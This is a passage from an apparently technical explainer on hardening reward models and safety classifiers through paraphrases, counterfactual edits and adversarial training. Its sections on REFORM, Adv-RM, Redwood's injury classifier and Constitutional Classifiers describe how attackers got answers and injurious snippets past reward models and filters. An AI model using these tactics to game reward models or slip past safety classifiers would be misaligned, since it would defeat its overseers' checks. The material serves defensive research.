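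The more stable scores also helped to choose better answers. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. In a separate test, they trained a policy on answers chosen this way. Another language model preferred the results from the penalised reward model to those from the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. Among answers of almost equal length, it preferred them in 58% and 57% of comparisons when choosing among samples on two sets of questions, and in 52% for the trained policy. With 100 to 250 comparisons in each group, 52% is too close to 50% to show a difference. The model that judged the answers had also written the paraphrases, so human ratings would be stronger evidence.

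### Changing one quality at a time

Training on paraphrases teaches a reward model to give similar scores to answers that mean the same thing. Contrast Instructions, an earlier test by Shen and colleagues, checks whether a reward model can distinguish between two similarly worded instructions that need different answers. A good model scores each answer higher when it is paired with the instruction it was written for. Wu and colleagues consider such work complementary to theirs. The hospital could use its altered trial reports for a similar test, because a model that ignored the report would give a summary the same score with both versions.

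Srivastava and colleagues trained for both properties with a method called Crome. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or damage one of them while changing as little else as possible. An improved version becomes the preferred answer in a new pair, and a damaged version becomes the rejected one. In the hospital, one edit might delete the mention of a side effect to make an answer less complete, and another might add a missing confidence interval to make it more precise.

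Such rewrites usually change something irrelevant too. A more complete summary tends to be longer, so a reward model could learn to prefer length. Instead of trying to list every irrelevant feature, Crome takes the same two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If the hospital attached both stroke summaries to a report on a trial of asthma inhalers, neither would be any use, and any preference the model still had would rest on something other than the fit with the report. Tied pairs have their own loss,

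$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is lowest, at 0.693, when the gap is zero, and rises to 1.127 at a gap of 2 in either direction.

The researchers trained on UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, and compared Crome with ordinary training and RRM, a method that adds answers from other questions. The results below are RewardBench accuracies for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

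| Training | Chat (%) | Chat Hard (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| RRM | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Crome | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 85.5 |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety. RRM did better on Chat Hard, the category closest to the problem of subtle errors, both in this comparison and with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but Crome did better on it with a smaller Gemma model.

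Crome's second Gemma-2-9B model, which compared two answers directly, beat RRM on 21 of 23 alterations in a reconstruction of reWordBench. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower on altered pairs than on unaltered ones, compared with a 21.5% drop for RRM. Crome's advantage on altered pairs came mostly from its higher accuracy on unaltered pairs, and only slightly from losing less accuracy when pairs were altered.

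Crome also chose better answers than the ordinary reward model when picking from a group of samples. With four samples, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better in 28% of cases, worse in 14% and tied in the rest. With 32 samples, Crome's choice was rated better in 45% and worse in 22%. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the growing lead as a sign of robustness to rare faults, which appear more often in large groups. However, Crome won about two thirds of the untied cases at every group size, and its lead grew because there were fewer ties.

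Srivastava and colleagues compared several sources of tied pairs. Unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. Rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one, while keeping its own style, gave the best result on altered pairs. Paraphrases, which Wu and colleagues used, also helped. However, Srivastava and colleagues warn that a rewrite can accidentally change the content, and that paraphrases don't vary in the same ways as real answers. Using an unrelated question avoids accidental changes because it requires no rewriting.

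The method works without a particularly strong editing model. When Gemma-3-27B made the edits instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the reward model averaged 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 80.6% for ordinary training.

A theoretical result suggests why editing relevant qualities could protect against irrelevant features that nobody has listed. In a simplified model, one part of the error in the learned reward shrinks as √(log(*k* + *ℓ*)/*m*), where *k* is the number of relevant qualities, *ℓ* the number of irrelevant features and *m* the number of edited examples. With five relevant qualities, going from 100 irrelevant features to 10,000 would only roughly double the number of examples needed to keep this part of the error constant. The proof assumes that each edit changes exactly one quality and never changes an irrelevant feature. Real edits break the second assumption when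 making an answer clearer also makes it longer, and the tied pairs are meant to solve this problem.

### Spending the budget on uncertain pairs

Wu and colleagues paraphrased every answer once. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead give most of the paraphrases to pairs that the current reward model finds hard to separate. Their method, MARS, measures the gap Δ for every training pair at the start of each pass through the data, and gives pair *i* the share

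$$q_i = \frac{e^{-\tau|\Delta_i|}}{\sum_j e^{-\tau|\Delta_j|}}$$

of a fixed budget. The parameter τ sets how strongly the method favours close pairs. With τ = 1 and a budget of 100 paraphrases, four pairs with gaps of 0, 1, 3 and −3 would get about 68, 25, 3 and 3. The program then combines every version of the preferred answer with every version of the rejected one, so three paraphrases of each would turn one pair into 16.

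The justification is based on the curvature of the loss, which measures how precisely a pair determines the model's parameters. For the linear model above, the curvature contains the factor σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)). This factor is 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.045 at a gap of 3 or −3, so pairs with small gaps are the most informative. The proof assumes that the new pairs have smaller gaps than all the original pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since the method works by finding original pairs with small gaps.

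The formula uses the size of the gap and ignores its direction. At a gap of −3, the reward model confidently prefers the worse answer and the pair's loss is 3.05, but MARS gives the pair the same priority as one with a gap of +3, which the model confidently gets right. The hospital's blind spot for false figures could produce such pairs. Replacing |Δ| with Δ would favour confident mistakes, but it would also favour wrongly labelled pairs. Close pairs can also end up wrongly labelled, because some contain two answers that are almost equally good, and a slightly clumsy paraphrase could reverse their correct order.

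In the main comparison, the reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model, and the policies had about 1 billion parameters. Policies trained with MARS won 52% to 58% of comparisons against policies trained on evenly spread paraphrases or on pairs from West-of-N, an existing method. These gains are modest and might not hold for larger reward models.

### Generating whole misleading answers

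Editing limits a search to errors that fit inside a real answer. Two methods from 2025 instead generate complete answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, present REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to steer a language model word by word. It works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the original pairs, then select the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss.
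2. For each selected question, take a policy that shares the human preferences and list its five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. Score the unfinished answer with each token added, and choose one that gives a low reward but still reads fluently. Repeat until the answer is complete. It should be a good answer that the reward model dislikes.
4. Do the same with a policy trained on reversed preferences, this time choosing tokens that give a high reward. This should produce a bad answer that the reward model likes.
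5. Keep a generated answer if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the other answer in the original pair. Add the corrected pair to the data and train a new reward model from scratch.

In step 4, the chosen token *v* maximises

$$r\big(x, [y_{<i}, v]\big) + \alpha \log \pi^-\big(v \mid x, y_{<i}\big)$$

where *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer so far, π⁻ is the policy with reversed preferences and α is the weight on fluency. The search relies on scores for unfinished answers, although the reward model learned only from finished ones.

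REFORM starts from the pairs with the lowest loss, which are those the reward model ranks correctly and with the most confidence. MARS makes the opposite choice and mostly avoids them. Pathmanathan and Huang cite earlier evidence that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns, but they do not compare starting from these pairs with starting from uncertain or random ones.

The search found plainly wrong scores. One reward model gave 6.03 to misspelled advice on stealing personal data, although the two correctly spelled answers in the training pair had scored 3.38 and 2.84. In another case, a user asked how to attack a bank's computers. A refusal with erratic capitals scored −1.21, while an answer describing ways to do it scored 2.08. Both of the original answers in that pair were harmful, so the refusal itself may have lowered the score more than the capitals did.

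These answers are very different from anything a competent policy would write. Considering ten or more tokens at each step would have found more high-scoring bad answers, but it made the text less readable, so the researchers stayed with five. They also tried making random changes and prompting a language model to vary named qualities. Both methods could find bad answers that scored too high, but mostly failed to find good answers that scored too low.

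Training on the generated answers made the reward model less vulnerable on average across four kinds of change (padding, repetition, misspelling and capitals), though slightly more vulnerable to capitals. The generated answers contain similar faults, so this is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar changes. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops are three and nine pairs, and either could be due to chance.

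Keeping the original data in the training set mattered much more. When the researchers continued training the finished reward model on the generated pairs alone, its accuracy on the second dataset fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. Adding a term to the training objective to keep the model's internal representations close to their old values raised this only to 52.32%. The 67.01% came from a new model trained on the original and generated data together. Film-review classifiers trained only on rewritten reviews had a similar weakness on original ones, but their accuracy did not fall as close to chance.

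### Training an opponent

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, go further from real answers. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy whose only task is to fool a target reward model. Since nobody labels its answers, the method uses another reward model as a check. If *R*₁ is the target's score and *R*₂ the other model's, the policy's reward for an answer is

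$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T(x)\\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold *T*(*x*) is the average score of an ordinary policy's answers to the same question, and *C* is a penalty large enough to make any answer below the threshold a failure. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12. With λ = 10 and a threshold of zero, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the other model gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 1 and 0.5 gets −4. Training therefore pushes the policy toward answers that score well with the target and very low with the other model. With equal weights on the two models, the success rate on a strict test fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero.

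The attacks exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models of the time. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to answers with no punctuation. Human raters agreed that the attack had worked in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. For TextFooler, a program that substitutes synonyms, the rates were 20%, 13% and 18%.

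This comparison does not show that small edits are a poor way to find errors. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attack's answer and the raters preferred an ordinary one. Replacing a word with a synonym is meant to preserve an answer's quality, so it should seldom make the answer worse. Changing 4.5% to 5.4% does make it worse, but Bukharin and colleagues did not test edits like this, which change the correct label.

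To train a more robust reward model, they paired each successful attack with an above-average answer from the ordinary policy, labelled the attack as the rejected answer, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. A policy could then train against the reward model for two to three times as many steps before its answers got worse, although in a simulated setting the best quality it reached improved only slightly. The reward model kept its ordinary accuracy, scoring 84.0% on RewardBench compared with 83.3% before.

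Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were so similar that adding more encouraged overfitting. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning tends to repeat whatever works, and a reward model learns little more from a thousand unpunctuated answers than from a hundred. The attacks also transferred poorly to other reward models. Those found on the Skywork model had a weak effect on others, and those found on one Nemotron model had no effect on the other. A developer would need to run the search again for each new reward model. Two rounds of the search brought the total computation to 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

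### What is lost by leaving real answers

The two methods can expose faults in the reward model that nobody would think to write an edit for, such as giving higher scores to answers that repeat questions. Training a policy against the reward model might eventually expose them too, but a hospital that only ranks summaries from a fixed policy is unlikely to encounter them.

Answers that differ greatly from real ones are also easier to label. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in the order of their data, then measured how the models' disagreement related to answer quality, as scored by a third, "gold" reward model. For the attacking policy's answers, the correlation was −0.70, so strong disagreement was a useful sign of a bad answer. For an ordinary policy's answers it was −0.05, or almost no relationship. Using disagreement to label bad answers automatically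 works for gibberish but would probably fail for a fluent summary with one wrong figure.

Adv-RM also fails when both reward models make the same mistake, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If the hospital trained two reward models on the same vague early summaries, both could learn to favor precise figures and give the false summary a high score. Adv-RM searches for answers that the two models score differently, so it would probably miss this one. REFORM needs no second reward model, but it takes its labels from the policy that wrote the answer, and a policy with good preferences can still get a number wrong. An editor who changes 4.5% to 5.4% with the trial report open knows which summary is better, regardless of how any reward model scores them.

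## Training a safety classifier through rounds of attack

People deliberately look for blind spots in a classifier that blocks harmful chatbot replies, whereas nobody is trying to get the hospital policy's mistakes past the judge. The classifier's developers can prepare it by paying people to attack it, training it on the attacks that succeed, and inviting new attacks on the retrained version. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2022 with their story classifier at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their models are now far out of date, but the experiment is still useful because the researchers compared classifiers from every stage of the process and later wrote openly about what had gone wrong.

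### The story generator

The researchers wanted a system that continues stories without ever injuring a character. GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, proposed the fourth sentence of each snippet, and the classifier, a version of DeBERTa with 304 million parameters, estimated the probability that the sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. The researchers chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them. Bruises, cuts and anything worse counted as injuries, as did illness and death.

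The prompts came from an archive of fan fiction. Injuries are rare there, so the researchers used rules of thumb to find stories likely to contain one. The word "sliced", for example, suggested an injury if the text also mentioned a weapon and no food. They then replaced the original fourth sentence with one generated by GPT-Neo and had contractors label the result. The sentences the classifier judged were therefore on-policy, but the stories were more violent than usual. About 10% of the training snippets contained an injury, compared with 2.4% of a random sample.

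### Three rounds of attack

In the first round, contractors wrote their own snippets on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they believed it described an injury.

GPT-3 then paraphrased these snippets, with instructions to change the names and details but keep the key events, including any injury implied in the last sentence. The program discarded paraphrases that the classifier caught and continued until it had 5 to 10 for each snippet that the classifier had missed.

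For the last round, the researchers built a tool that helps people rewrite an existing snippet. It uses the gradient to estimate which words affect the score most, as image attacks do with pixels, and highlights them. When the contractor clicks on a word, a language model proposes plausible replacements, and the tool ranks them by how much each would lower the score. The contractor can also insert words or type a different replacement. This is similar to the automatic word-substitution search, except that a person decides after each change whether the injury is still there.

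The researchers compared the original classifier with the classifiers trained after each round. To keep the training set at 166,210 snippets, they removed one randomly chosen original snippet for every attack they added.

| Training data | Attacks added | Share labelled injurious (%) | Original snippets remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original data only | 0 | – | 166,210 |
| Plus hand-written attacks | 1,492 | 46 | 164,718 |
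| Plus automatic paraphrases | 12,514 | 21 | 152,204 |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62 | 147,300 |

Although the fixed total means that a better result cannot come from having more examples, it could come partly from having more that describe injuries. By the shares in the table, about 6,350 of the 18,910 attacks were injurious, whereas the snippets they replaced would have included about 1,900 injurious ones.

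The table also shows why attacks need fresh labels. Contractors were supposed to submit only snippets they believed were injurious, but only 46% of the hand-written attacks were labelled injurious. The share was even lower for the paraphrases, because many of their seeds contained no injury and the program kept only versions that the classifier passed, which favoured versions that had lost the injury. If the researchers had assumed that every attack was injurious, up to two thirds of the new labels would have been wrong.

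Only the tool-assisted rewrites resemble small edits to existing text, and even in those, contractors could change as much as they liked. The hand-written attacks didn't start from existing text, and the paraphrases were deliberately loose. One of the examples that GPT-3 received as a guide turns a fight beside some water into a stabbing by a fence, with different characters. Tool-assisted rewrites made up 26% of the attacks and 3% of the final training set. Every classifier in the comparison that trained on them also trained on the other two kinds of attack, so the results can't be credited to small edits alone.

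### Twice as long to find a failure

The main measure was how long contractors took to find an injurious snippet that the classifier passed. The figures are average minutes per success, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Training on the attacks roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a successful attack, both with and without the tool. The tool cut that time by about 35% for the original classifier and 41% for the final one, and contractors found the work much more frustrating without it.

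Contractors using the tool also took longer to fool each new classifier than the one before. Training on hand-written attacks and paraphrases therefore gave the classifier some protection against tool-assisted rewrites before it had trained on any.

The researchers next ran every classifier on the attacks that contractors had aimed at the others. Later classifiers caught more of the attacks aimed at earlier ones, and the final classifier caught the most. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. If training had created new blind spots, the original classifier should have caught many of those attacks. Most of the remaining failures were therefore probably old blind spots that three rounds of training had not fixed.

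The failures may also have become milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten attacks that had fooled each classifier, without knowing which classifier it was, and gave somewhat lower ratings to attacks on the later classifiers. The worst attack on the original classifier referred to the loss of a hand, while the worst on the final classifier only hinted that a character's father was dead. This evidence is weak because it comes from 40 ratings by one person.

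On ordinary snippets, each classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries, too few to show whether the training had helped or harmed.

All these results depend on a very strict threshold. The researchers chose the lowest one at which raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. At that threshold, the classifiers blocked any snippet with an estimated injury risk above roughly 0.2%, so they rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. A story generator can propose another sentence when one is rejected, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be of little use.

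Ziegler and colleagues also tried to replace the contractors with a language model, which they trained with reinforcement learning to write snippets that two classifiers disagreed about. Many of its snippets were harmless ones that one classifier had wrongly flagged, and the model produced too little variety. Three years later, Bukharin and colleagues had a similar problem with repetitive attacks on reward models.

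### Criticism and reassessment

When Redwood announced the work, critics objected that a doubling was a small gain for a project aiming at near-perfect reliability. One critic had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, so that an unassisted person could no longer find a failure. Members of the team agreed that they had hoped for more, but replied that the classifier was still hard to fool by the standards of machine learning, that a small model could not learn much from 4,900 tool-assisted rewrites, and that they had made more progress on attack than on defence.

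Some of the more impressive figures also had little to do with adversarial training. Filtering with the adversarially trained classifier cut the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4% to an estimated 0.002%, but the original classifier had already reached 0.003% at an equally strict threshold. The team had calculated that finding a failure cost about $8 with the tool and about $10,000 by labelling random snippets. A reader pointed out that the fair comparison was with people attacking the classifier without the tool. The researchers then ran that test, which produced the figures of 20 and 44 minutes.

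The team's own reassessment was harsher than most of the criticism. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the study's first author, Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), said that the team had fallen well short of its aim and regretted the announcement's positive tone. Another team member had used the tool to build, in about 40 minutes, a snippet that plainly describes a character's instant death. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass.

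The classifier had also learned surprisingly little from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have let through more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites, although labellers had judged most of them injurious. The longer attack times must therefore have come mostly from shifts near the bottom of the scale, where a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is enough to block a snippet. Such shifts are useful almost exclusively to developers who can tolerate a very strict threshold.

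According to dmz, the contractors' instructions were part of the trouble. The contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. They also reused simple tactics, which kept working because the researchers updated the target classifier only once during the tool-assisted round.

The post also suggests that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. If the hospital's edits had a recognisable style too, its judge could do well on a test written by the same editors without getting better at finding real errors. More frequent retraining might have helped, because recognisable attacks would have stopped working and contractors would have had to write ones that looked like ordinary text.

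The team thought its own poor choices could explain the result and an easier task might have gone better, so it did not conclude that adversarial training fails. Other critics later said the failure was predictable after nearly a decade of broken defences, particularly since the attackers could change a text in any way. A researcher who advised the team's next project defended the choice of problem but thought the team should have started with the simplest possible task. The next project used simpler tasks but also made less progress than the team wanted, and the team stopped after several months.

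### Attacks compared with ordinary examples

Redwood's experiment does not show whether ordinary new examples of injuries would have helped as much as attacks. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) had made that comparison with a classifier of offensive messages. The starting classifier was a BERT model trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In each of three rounds, crowdworkers wrote 1,000 offensive messages that the current classifier passed as safe. From the second round on, each message had to fool the original classifier too. Other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without having to fool a classifier. For every offensive message, the researchers added nine safe ones from a collection of small talk.

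Workers could earn up to five points by fooling the classifier, with two tries for each point. Their average score was 4.56 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. About 18% of ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the attacks, so a classifier relying on rude words would tend to miss the attacks. The attacks also used the word "not" at least twice as often as the ordinary messages.

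The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The second and third classifiers learned from the same number of new messages.

| Test messages | Original classifier | Plus ordinary messages | Plus attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
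| Attacks from all three rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scores zero on the attacks because only messages that fooled it were included. Training on ordinary messages raised the score substantially, and training on attacks raised it considerably more. But on both other tests, the classifier trained on attacks did worse than the one trained on ordinary messages.

After training on the attacks, the classifier flagged more of the Wikipedia comments. Its false negative rate was 13.9%, down from 18.5% for the original classifier, but the share of its flags that were mistaken rose from 14.7% to 28.7%. Dinan and colleagues suspect that the final version had adapted too closely to the attacks. The choice of safe messages may also have contributed, because the new safe examples were friendly small talk and only the offensive ones were difficult. A developer could add difficult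 safe examples by editing each attack just enough to make it acceptable.

The classifiers were also less resistant to attacks in conversations than to attacks using single messages. When workers could reply to an existing conversation, their average score against the best classifier rose from 1.6 to 2.89. One worker replied to someone with a job at a petrol station by saying that their own dream was not to work at one, a remark that is offensive only in context. After training on 3,000 such replies, the best classifier scored 66.4 when given the preceding conversation and 59.0 when given only the reply.

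Neither study ran more than a few rounds, which may be too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. Workers wrote new statements about the same small set of passages in every round. Some workers had no model to fool, some had to fool a fixed model, and others had to fool a model that the researchers kept updating.

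For the first four rounds, ordinary statements from workers who weren't trying to fool a model gave better results than attacks. A small batch of attacks probably concentrates on a few weaknesses, while ordinary statements cover the task more evenly. Over the longer run, models trained on attacks against the updated model made 26% fewer errors on the researchers' own test set than models trained on ordinary statements. A developer who had stopped after three rounds, as Redwood did, would have concluded that the attacks weren't worth the money.

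But Wallace and colleagues found no such gain on test sets from other sources. The extra rounds may have improved the models mainly on those passages, with little benefit on new ones. The hospital would face the same risk if its doctors kept inserting errors into summaries of the same few trials.

### Augmented data in newer safety classifiers

People write attacks slowly, so developers of more recent safety classifiers have language models generate most of the training data and then vary it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built two classifiers, one for users' questions and one for the chatbot's replies, to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

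1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. In chemistry, for example, the harmless list includes explanations of school-level topics.
2. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes questions across these categories, with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. Language models paraphrase and translate the examples, vary the chatbot's standing instructions, and add known kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They also combine these changes.
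4. A language model receives descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones.
5. The developers add harmless questions and replies that they collected from contractors, to limit false alarms.

Step 3 applies label-preserving edits like those other developers make to real examples, but the examples it starts from are synthetic. The harmless categories serve part of the purpose of label-changing edits, because they give the classifier acceptable questions on the same subjects as forbidden ones. Sharma and colleagues call these categories essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

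The classifier for replies also learns from unfinished text, so that it can stop a harmful reply partway. For a reply of *T* tokens with label *y*, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\big(y \mid x_{1:t}\big)$$

where *x*₁:ₜ is the first *t* tokens, *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and the first term keeps the model in practice at predicting text. A harmful reply of 200 tokens thus also serves as a 10-token example and a 50-token example, both labelled harmful. The first ten tokens may be innocuous by themselves. The classifier has to learn where such openings tend to lead.

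Anthropic tested two versions of the system. It invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten of its forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 hours, none had obtained answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, which was not part of the human test, was trained with a new constitution on chemical weapons. It raised refusals of real user traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of its training, while an unguarded model refused 14%.

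These results are much stronger than Redwood's, but they also reflect larger models, more data and a pair of classifiers, so they don't show how much the paraphrases and translations contributed.

Another developer's paper, *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), describes a simpler mix of one million synthetic user queries, of which 800,000 were newly generated and 200,000 were paraphrases. Exactly half of each group were safe. This balance is a sensible precaution because, if all the paraphrases were unsafe, the classifier could treat the paraphrasing model's style as a sign of danger.

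Synthetic text can be unrealistic even when the labels are balanced. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that synthetic prompts tend to be more grammatical and explicit than real ones, and that a classifier can learn those traits instead of the safety policy. Its developers therefore have the generating model imitate the length, tone and vocabulary of a realistic request. They produce harmful prompts and harmless counterparts in pairs, so that style is less likely to reveal the label. Language models also tend to write more than requested, so the developers adjust the mix of requested lengths and keep short, fragmentary prompts from being padded out. They also rewrite some prompts to sound more human.

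HaloGuard's method is nearly the reverse of a small edit, because it keeps only a realistic style and supplies new content. It can cover all 2,940 subcategories in the developers' safety policy, including harms that real users have rarely asked about. But a language model generates the requests, and they may not match what a person with that intention would ask for, even when the tone is realistic.

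## Checking whether inserted errors resemble real errors

An error inserted into a real answer may be unlike any the policy makes on its own. The edit may also leave traces that reveal the error. In either case, the judge can do well on edited test examples but badly in use.

### Marks of editing

Suppose the hospital's summary, with its stroke rates of 4.5% and 6.0%, also stated that the drug cut strokes by a quarter. If an editor changes only the 4.5% to 5.4%, the two rates imply a cut of a tenth, which contradicts the stated quarter, so the judge can reject the summary without checking the trial report. When the policy misreads a figure, it may calculate the reduction from the misread figure, which leaves the summary consistent. A judge that has learned to look for contradictions within a summary would miss that error.

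*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) used rules to insert errors into news sentences, and some of these errors are noticeable without the source article. One rule replaced a football coach's name with another name from the article and produced "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which looks wrong by itself. Another changed a $12.6 million lien to $3.45 million, which a judge can detect only by reading the article.

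Larger edits may make inserted errors easier to recognize. According to *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), changing a program in several places can alter a model's representation of the code enough to make the bug easy to detect.

The hospital can test whether editing leaves marks by training a second judge that is given the summaries but not the trial reports. If this judge can tell edited summaries from untouched ones, it must be using something in the text. Some natural errors also look implausible without the report, so the hospital should run the same judge on summaries with natural errors for comparison.

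One remedy is to add the same artifacts to correct examples. Kryściński and colleagues randomly repeated or deleted words in both correct and incorrect sentences. They also paraphrased sentences by translating them into another language and back, then made incorrect versions of both the originals and the paraphrases. The classifier therefore could not use a translated style to predict the label.

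### Detectors that failed on real bugs

By 2022, researchers had trained many bug detectors by inserting bugs into correct programs, because real bugs were scarce. The detectors could exceed 90% accuracy on test bugs inserted the same way, but when they scanned real software, fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev investigated this gap in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022). Their models are now outdated, but their tests separate two causes that developers can easily confuse.

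They began with a detector for bugs in which a programmer uses the wrong variable, and ran it on three test sets:

1. The first contained 336 correct functions and 336 with an inserted bug. The detector was almost perfect.
2. The second replaced the inserted bugs with 336 real ones from the histories of public projects. Recall, the share of bugs that the detector finds, fell by 56 percentage points. Precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, fell by only 7.
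3. The third kept the real bugs and raised the number of correct functions to 61,539. Precision fell to 3%.

The second test changes the kind of bug, and the third changes how rare bugs are. Rarity has a large effect on precision. In a later experiment, a detector trained only on inserted bugs had a recall of 35.4% and a precision of 3.4% on the third test set. It found 119 bugs and wrongly flagged about 3,350 correct functions, or 5.4% of them. At the same rates, a test with the same bugs but only 336 correct functions would produce 18 false alarms and a precision of 87%.

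Precision therefore collapsed mostly because real bugs were rare, and it would have collapsed even if the inserted bugs had been perfectly realistic. The fall in recall is better evidence that the inserted bugs were unrealistic. A developer can check whether inserted errors resemble real ones by comparing the judge's false negative rates on the two kinds.

### Inserted bugs first, real bugs second

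He et al. proposed training a bug detector in two stages. The first uses about 150,000 functions with inserted bugs and the same number of correct ones. An extra term in the loss pushes apart the detector's internal representations of each buggy function and its original, which would otherwise be nearly identical. The second stage uses between 469 and 872 real bugs, depending on the bug type, and 73,000 to 119,000 correct functions from the same projects.

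With so many correct functions, easy examples could swamp the few bugs. The researchers therefore used the focal loss,

$$-(1-p)^2 \log p$$

where *p* is the probability assigned to the correct label. At *p* = 0.9 the first factor reduces the usual loss to 1% of its value, while at *p* = 0.3 it keeps 49%.

The table shows precision and recall on real bugs at the rate they naturally occur in the test projects. "Wrong operator" covers mistakes such as writing "<" instead of "<=", and "swapped arguments" means passing a function its inputs in the wrong order.

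| Training | Wrong variable: precision / recall (%) | Wrong operator: precision / recall (%) | Swapped arguments: precision / recall (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inserted bugs only | 3.4 / 35.4 | 9.7 / 49.1 | 1.3 / 39.8 |
| Real bugs only | 0 / 0 | 47.7 / 25.9 | 0 / 0 |
| Both, in one stage | 5.7 / 24.1 | 13.0 / 41.6 | 2.0 / 32.9 |
| Two stages, inserted bugs in both | 35.6 / 6.3 | 26.9 / 5.9 | 44.2 / 7.7 |
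| Inserted bugs, then real bugs | 64.8 / 13.7 | 52.3 / 44.0 | 73.7 / 5.7 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the second stage contains real bugs. Including them raised precision and recall for wrong variables and wrong operators. For swapped arguments, it raised precision but slightly lowered recall, and the final detector found just 14 of 246 bugs. The inserted bugs were still useful, because training on real bugs alone failed completely for two of the three types.

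Compared with training on inserted bugs only, the full method reduced recall for every type of bug, though much less for wrong operators. Part of the drop occurred because the detector was more cautious, which a developer could offset by lowering the warning threshold. Average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds, was three to four times as high with the full method for wrong variables and wrong operators, but not clearly higher for swapped arguments.

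Training on a very small sample of real bugs can also make the detector flag too few bugs. For the first two types, recall fell as the researchers added real bugs to the training data and began to recover only when they used 16% to 32% of the real training data, or very roughly 100 to 280 bugs.

The researchers also tried BugLab, a system that learns which bugs to insert while it trains the detector. With a different kind of network, a detector trained only on BugLab's bugs had a precision of just 3.1% for wrong operators and 1.2% for wrong variables. After a second stage of training on real bugs, starting from BugLab's bugs helped only with wrong operators, where recall was 32.2%, against 11.8% when starting from randomly inserted bugs. For wrong variables, neither version found more than four of the 336 bugs.

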